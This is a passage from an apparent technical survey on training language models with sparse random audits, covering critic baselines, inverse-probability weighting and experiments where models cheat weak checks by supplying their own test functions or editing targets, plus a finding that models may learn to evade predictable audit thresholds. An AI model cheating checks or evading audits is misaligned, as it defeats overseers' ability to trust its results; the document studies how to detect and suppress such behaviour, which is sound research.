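The gains from choosing audits cleverly have been modest. In one of Ameur and colleagues' simulations, uniform auditing had about 8% more variance than the best possible allocation. On Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, Gao and colleagues' full method needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, while the strongest alternative needed about 1,100.

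### Extra inputs for the critic

A critic can also use information that the policy never sees, such as a reference solution. *Le Critique* shows that this adds no bias if, given the text so far, the extra information is independent of the next token. A reference solution meets this condition because it exists before the model writes anything. Other outputs to the same prompt, and their rewards, also meet it because the model writes them independently. The output's own later tokens, its reward, and any feedback on it do not meet the condition.

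The last restriction applies fully to b but only partly to h. A test result for the finished output depends on its tokens, so using it in b would cancel part of the signal. Using it in h is safe because h cancels in the average over the coin, before the policy gradient is taken. The expert's notes on an output are unsafe in both b and h, since they exist only if the coin selected that output. Notes on an earlier output to the same prompt are safe in both.

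With uniform audits, the critic can take Z as an input because the choice of which outputs to audit doesn't depend on the text. The best prediction of Zr/p from the state and Z is (Z/p)V(s), so the audit-aware baseline is an ordinary critic with an extra input for whether the expert checked the output. If p depends on the finished text, Z carries information about later tokens, and a critic that uses Z without restriction can bias the gradient, although the product (Z/p)V̂(s) still does not.

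*Le Critique* tests giving the critic extra inputs by training models with 4 billion parameters, with λ = 1 and a reward for every output. The critic with extra inputs led to a higher final training reward than an ordinary critic in all four comparisons, and it beat the group average in all three comparisons that included that baseline. The largest gain was in Sudoku, where the critic received the solved grid. An ordinary critic has to work out most of the puzzle to judge a single move. In a task about predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, the critic's only extra inputs were the three other answers in the group and their rewards. It still beat the group average, and an ordinary critic did not. Each result averages two or three runs.

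Rare audits make other answers much less useful as inputs. With an audit probability of 0.01, there is only a 3% chance that at least one of three other answers has an audited reward. If a prompt has no reference solution, paying an expert to write one could be worthwhile when the model answers that prompt many times. The reference can remove most of the noise if it helps h grade finished outputs, but in an ordinary baseline for zero-filled rewards, even a perfect prediction of the reward would remove only 1% of it.

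*Le Critique* also proposes a safeguard against poor critics, called TETHER. It mixes the leave-one-out average with the critic's prediction:

b = (1 − ρ) b_LOO + ρ V̂

The program chooses the ρ that best predicts the observed rewards, smooths it over time, and applies it only to the next batch, so no output affects its own baseline. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks, although it did worse than the group average on Sudoku. With zero-filled rewards, a few audited successes would dominate both the leave-one-out average and the fit for ρ. The program would do better to fit ρ on audited outputs with their true rewards, pooled over many batches.

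### Which designs have been used in training

Language-model training runs have tested the proxy-filled reward and extra critic inputs, but not together. Li and colleagues, who study models that cheat on weak checks, trained on proxy-filled rewards without a critic. They used an ordinary baseline, the group average of the corrected rewards, which ignores the coin. They also tried dropping unaudited groups from the update, as the audit-aware baseline would, but they chose the groups by how many outputs passed the weak check and did not weight them by audit probability. Moya and colleagues added the weighted audits to the policy's update as a separate gradient and left the reward unchanged.

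Li and colleagues also prove that dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes a per-output correction. In a group of K outputs, no normalized advantage can exceed (K − 1)/√K in size, which is 3.75 for a group of 16. A correction of −99 therefore has little more effect than one of −10, and every other output in the group, including any uncaught cheat, gets a small positive advantage. They avoid this by omitting the division or by correcting the normalized advantages of a whole group instead of single rewards.

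Two other methods for language models are similar. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) develops a doubly robust method for training on human preferences. Its reference policy has a role similar to that of the audit probability, and its reward model has a role similar to that of the proxy. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) trains on true labels for some prompts and on labels derived from the model's own answers for the rest. It picks informative prompts for true labeling and doesn't correct errors in the derived labels, so the unbiasedness argument doesn't apply.

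Three methods seem to have no published tests in language-model training: the audit-aware baseline with a learned critic, the critic trained only on randomly audited outputs, and the separate predictors for proxy and correction. Short proofs show that they are unbiased, but the variances in this section mostly assume exact values and known error rates. How close a real critic can get to these variances with five labels per batch is an open question.

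## What training runs with partial audits have shown

No published training run seems to have trained a critic on inverse-probability-weighted rewards. The closest evidence is three sets of experiments from September and October 2026, which train without a critic and audit only some outputs. They show whether partial audits can stop a model from exploiting a faulty proxy, and how much the noise from random audits harms training.

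### Why proxy scores can't replace audits

Moya and colleagues prove that a program cannot, in general, find a proxy's mistakes by studying the proxy's own scores, which makes audits more important. In their setting, an automatic check accepts every correct output and some wrong ones, called *accepted errors*.

The proof divides the accepted outputs into two sets, A and B, and compares two possible worlds. In the first, the outputs in A are correct and those in B are wrong. In the second, the reverse is true. The check accepts both sets in both worlds, so with the same random numbers, both training runs produce identical outputs, scores and gradients. A monitor that uses only this record must label each output the same way in both worlds, so each label is wrong in one of them. Similarly, an update that makes the outputs in B less likely reduces errors in the first world and correct answers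 in the second.

The argument also applies to a critic trained only on proxy rewards, because its predictions come from the same record. It rules out a guarantee of the right answer, but luck or outside knowledge could still lead to one. A person who understands the task may immediately recognize which world is real, and an audit settles the question for the output it checks.

Without audits, training can favor the errors even though the check rewards both kinds of accepted output equally. Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers: a correct one with probability P_C, an accepted error with probability P_E, and a rejected one. If the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, then under exact gradient ascent log(P_E/P_C) changes at the rate

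(1 − P_C − P_E)(P_E − P_C)

Whichever accepted answer is more common therefore gains on the other.

Moya and colleagues found that the outcome also depended on the starting point in a toy problem with eight prompts, 48 possible answers per prompt, and exact gradients. The check accepted two thirds of the answers at first. When 10% of the accepted answers were wrong, correctness rose together with acceptance. With 30% wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and with 50% wrong it fell from the start. A small neural network showed the same pattern. After they added a correction based on a fixed set of audited answers, the network still produced many accepted errors if the set was small, but almost none if it covered most of the errors.

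### A separate correction from random audits

For a language model, Moya and colleagues use random audits and inverse-probability weighting. Since m − r is 1 for an accepted error and 0 for any other output, the gradient of the probability of accepted errors is

∇P_E = E[ (m − r) ∇ log π ]

where π is the probability of the whole output. Averaging (Z/p)(m − r) ∇ log π over all outputs estimates this without bias. Subtracting the estimate from the gradient of the proxy reward would give exactly the gradient of the proxy-filled reward.

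Their method differs from this by taking a second step against the estimated gradient after each ordinary GRPO step. The second step is at least as long as the first, whatever the size of the estimate, so the factor 1/p cancels if all accepted outputs have the same audit probability p. The experiment therefore tests whether a few audits give a useful update direction, but not how rare, large values affect training.

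The task is to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code from a lookup table. The check covers only the last two of the 12 resulting digits, and every prompt includes a hint in which those two are right and the rest contains mistakes. Copying the hint therefore produces an accepted error, a wrong output that passes the check. The team trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, for 20 rounds of 16 outputs each. Before this training, 30.5% of its outputs were correct and 39.1% were accepted errors. The results table shows averages over five runs. The "projected" version removes the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate.

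| Method | Accepted outputs audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Direct correction | 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Direct correction | 50% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| Projected correction | 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Direct correction | 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

With a quarter of accepted outputs audited, the projected correction needed only 72 audits per run. However, the task has essentially one way to cheat, so a single caught error gives the model a lot of information about all the others. Under full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it, though the direct correction caught up later.

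### Two coding tasks with a rationed check

Li and colleagues test audits on harder tasks in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. A strong check audits some of the *weak passes*, which are outputs that pass a weak check. A weak pass is a cheat if it would fail the strong check.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Programming problems | Reach a target number by arithmetic |
| Typical cheat | Supplying its own test function | Changing the target in its own file |
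| Model | Qwen3-4B, training a small adapter | Qwen2.5-3B, training all parameters |
| Outputs per step | 16 prompts × 16 | 32 prompts × 8 |
| Weak reward for a pass (a) | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Weak reward for an ordinary failure (b) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cheats at the start | 24.2% of outputs | 25.4% of outputs |
| Audit budget | 33% of weak passes | 28% of weak passes |

All runs last 40 steps and start from a model that has already learned to cheat. The main comparisons have three runs with different random seeds, while many others have only one. The team committed to each comparison's measures and decision rules before starting it.

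In most of the designs, the target reward for a cheat is c = 2b − a, where a is the reward for an undetected cheat and b is the reward for an ordinary failure. This target is −2.5 in LeetCode and −0.8 in Countdown-Code, as far below the reward for an ordinary failure as the reward for an undetected cheat is above it. If every weak pass in a group is a cheat, the program audits them all, and the other outputs all have reward b, this target flips the sign of every advantage in the group. Treating the cheats as ordinary failures would only set the advantages to zero.

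| Method | What it audits | What a caught cheat changes |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass rule | Whole groups, fewest weak passes first | Its reward becomes c |
| Unweighted random audits | Random groups or random weak passes | Its reward becomes c |
| Per-output weighting | Each weak pass with probability p | Its reward becomes a + (c − a)/p |
| Group correction | Each group with probability p | All the group's advantages change, with the change divided by p |
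| Full audit | Every weak pass | Its reward becomes c |

The group correction comes from a blog post by Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman, published on October 23, 2026. As Li and colleagues describe it, the post measures the variance of different random audits on recorded attempts by coding agents, without training a model. The correction has the same form as the proxy-filled reward, but it applies to advantages:

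Âᵢ = Aᵢ(weak) + (Z/p)(Aᵢ(full) − Aᵢ(weak))

Here Aᵢ(weak) is output i's advantage under the weak check, and Aᵢ(full) is its advantage after auditing all the group's weak passes. Z is the same for the whole group. Averaged over the coin flip, the result equals Aᵢ(full).

The low-pass rule is not designed to be unbiased. It gives most groups with many weak passes zero probability of an audit, and it does not weight the audits it makes. It targets low-pass groups because GRPO rewards a cheat most when few other outputs in the group pass. If all failures have the same reward, a pass in a group of 16 has a normalized advantage of 3.75 when it is the only pass and 0.56 when it is one of 12. An audit in a low-pass group therefore usually removes a larger push toward cheating.

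### Random audits without weights

On LeetCode problems, the low-pass rule nearly eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three runs. Random audits with the same penalty and budget failed to do this. In the last ten steps, cheats made up 36% to 52% of outputs when the program audited random groups and 46% to 56% when it audited random weak passes, compared with 53% in a run without audits.

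The average reward for cheating explains much of this failure. If the program audits each weak pass with probability 0.33, a cheat earns on average

0.67 × 3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5) = 1.52

which is still three times the 0.5 for an ordinary failure. Inverse-probability weighting would lower the average to −2.5. The LeetCode runs also divide by the group's standard deviation, so the average reward doesn't determine the update exactly, but it shows why a random check with a fixed penalty can leave cheating profitable.

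The low-pass rule also used about half as many audits as random group auditing did, because its budget is a share of the weak passes and there were fewer of those once the cheats disappeared. In the first five steps, when the runs were still similar, 55% to 63% of its audits found a cheat, compared with 44% to 46% for random groups.

### What the noise costs

In Countdown-Code, both unbiased methods suppressed cheating. Over the last ten steps, it stayed below 1% with per-output weighting and between 0.35% and 2.19% with the group correction. But models trained with these methods did worse at the task itself than models trained with the low-pass rule. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, on 1,000 problems not used in training.

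| Method, compared with the low-pass rule | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-output weighting | −6.1 | −11.8 | −7.3 |
| Group correction | −8.0 | −11.5 | −10.0 |
| Group correction with more audits of low-pass groups | −1.2 | Not run | Not run |
| Full audit | +2.1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |

On any given batch, the group correction in the last row has the same average update as a full audit, and a full audit did about as well as the low-pass rule. The loss of 8 to 11.5 points must therefore come from the randomness of the estimate, which depends on how the program distributes its audits. This is direct evidence that an unbiased training signal can produce a worse model than a biased one with less noise.

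Shifting the audits toward low-pass groups, while still weighting each by its own probability, recovered 6.8 of the 8 lost points in the only run that used this method. Li and colleagues chose those probabilities with the help of 5,250 strong-check labels that they did not count in the run's budget of about 1,500. They also have not identified which part of the randomness causes the loss.

For per-output weighting, the match with the full audit is less exact. That method ran without dividing by the group's standard deviation, while the low-pass rule ran with it. This difference doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the low-pass rule did even better without the division, beating per-output weighting by 14.0 and 9.4 points in the two runs tested. Unfinished answers don't explain it either, because when the models continued 1,779 answers that had reached the length limit, only nine became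 correct.

The results were milder on LeetCode, where the group correction suppressed cheating in two of three runs and left it at 3.44% in the third. Accuracy with the correction was not detectably different from accuracy with the low-pass rule. But LeetCode accuracy barely changed even when a model cheated on half of the problems, so this comparison could easily miss a real loss.

The average update still affects whether cheating disappears. Before 16 of the runs, the team calculated the average advantage that cheats would receive at the starting checkpoint and predicted from its sign whether training would suppress them. Thirteen predictions were right, and the other three runs ended between the thresholds for success and failure. However, the size of this average was a poor predictor of how much cheating remained. One audit rule made the average more negative than the low-pass rule did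 but left more cheating after training.

The version of the low-pass rule that dropped unaudited groups matched the original on cheating and training accuracy. But its outputs grew longer, and 34.4% of its answers to new problems were unusable, almost all because they hit the length limit. The team also adapted Moya and colleagues' projected correction, because the original version ruined the model in one step. With the adapted version, cheating rose to 64.8%, compared with 15.2% for the correction without projection. Each of these results comes from a single run.

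### Why dividing by the standard deviation undoes the weights

Dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes per-output weighting, as described earlier, because a large correction also increases the standard deviation.

Li and colleagues give an example from Countdown-Code with a group of eight outputs, four of them cheats and four ordinary failures. An audit catches one cheat, whose reward drops from 1.2 to −5.94. After division by the group's standard deviation, its advantage is −2.42, while each of the three uncaught cheats gets +0.59 and each failure gets +0.17. The update still favors the uncaught cheats over the ordinary failures.

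The average effect is the sum of the cheats' advantages divided by the group size. It is +0.468 without an audit, −0.468 with a full audit, and +0.016 with weighted random audits, so weighted random audits almost remove the push toward cheating but do not reverse it. In a training run, adding the division to per-output weighting raised late cheating from 0.82% to 19.06%.

Rarer audits make this worse. The paper proves a limit on how far audits of single outputs can move this average, and that limit approaches zero as the audit probability does. For the same group at p = 0.01, at least 92% of the original push toward cheating would remain, however large the weighted penalty.

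### When the budget gets smaller

The low-pass rule's advantage depends on having enough audits. In LeetCode, it suppressed cheating when 20% of weak passes could be audited, but with a 10% budget, cheating remained at 40% and 45% in two runs. There were too few audited groups to outweigh the cheats that training rewarded in unaudited groups.

Weights helped when 10% of groups were audited. The group correction brought cheating down to 0.82%, and multiplying the low-pass rule's corrections by 3.1 brought it down to 0.04%. These are single runs, but they suggest that biased, unweighted rules can't simply replace weighted ones when audits become rare. A smaller audit budget increases both the noise from weighting and the bias from leaving the weights out.

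A harsher penalty did not keep cheating low. With a 10% audit budget and a reward of −11.5 for caught cheats, the low-pass rule reduced cheating to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20. Cheating then rose to 10.2% by step 40 and to 44.9% within ten steps of a continued run. All the 40-step results therefore warrant caution, since a method that seems to work by step 20 can still fail later.

Audits as rare as 2% of all outputs appear in Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, where the proxy is a small reward model and the trusted score comes from two larger ones. Their main runs last 600 steps of 512 outputs each and use leave-one-out baselines. An unaudited output gets its proxy reward m, and an audited one gets

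r − F × max(0, m − r − τ)

The fine F applies only if the proxy overrates the output by more than the tolerance τ. The team varied the audit probability p while keeping the expected fine, pF, constant, so rarer audits carried larger fines. Rare audits with large fines were barely better than no audits. Raising p from 2% to 20% increased the model's win rate, as judged by separate models, by about 4 percentage points.

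This fits the idea that rare, large penalties are a poor training signal, but the formula shows another possible cause. The average reward for an output is

m − p(m − r) − pF × max(0, m − r − τ)

The last term stays constant as the audit rate changes, but the middle term does not. Auditing 20% of outputs removes a fifth of the proxy's error from the average reward before any fine is applied, while auditing 2% removes a fiftieth. More frequent audits therefore make the average reward more accurate as well as reducing the noise. A test that isolates the effect of noise would have to weight the whole correction by 1/p, as the proxy-filled reward does.

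Wang and colleagues also found that random audits were as efficient per audit as targeted ones. When the program instead audited every output that crossed a fixed threshold of suspicion, slightly more outputs than expected fell just below it. They regard this as a first sign that a model can learn to evade a predictable audit rule.

### From one audit in four to one in a hundred

Most of these audit rates are far above the 1% in the running example, and the noise grows quickly as the rate falls. With per-output weighting in Countdown-Code, the coin that decides whether to audit adds a variance of (a − c)²(1 − p)/p to the reward of a cheat. This variance is about 10 at p = 0.28, where it accompanied a loss of 6 to 12 points. At p = 0.01 it would be 396, about 38 times as large.

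There would also be very few audits to learn from. A full audit of a Countdown-Code run checked about 5,000 weak passes, so auditing 1% of them would give about 50 audits in 40 steps. At the starting rate of cheating, those audits would catch roughly two cheats every three steps. Longer runs would collect more audits, but a model can learn to cheat more in the meantime.

In both of their tasks, Li and colleagues could run the strong check on every output, which let them measure cheating precisely. They did not test an expensive check, such as review by a human expert.

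None of the three studies used a critic, so they can't show what bootstrapping would do. Countdown-Code would be a good place to test this, because the strong check can score many continuations of any unfinished output to provide its true value. One could train a critic on weighted rewards at several audit rates, compare λ = 0.95 with λ = 1, and add a critic trained only on audited outputs. The test would also need a full-audit control with the same critic, to distinguish the harm caused by rare audits from the errors critics make even when every reward is available.
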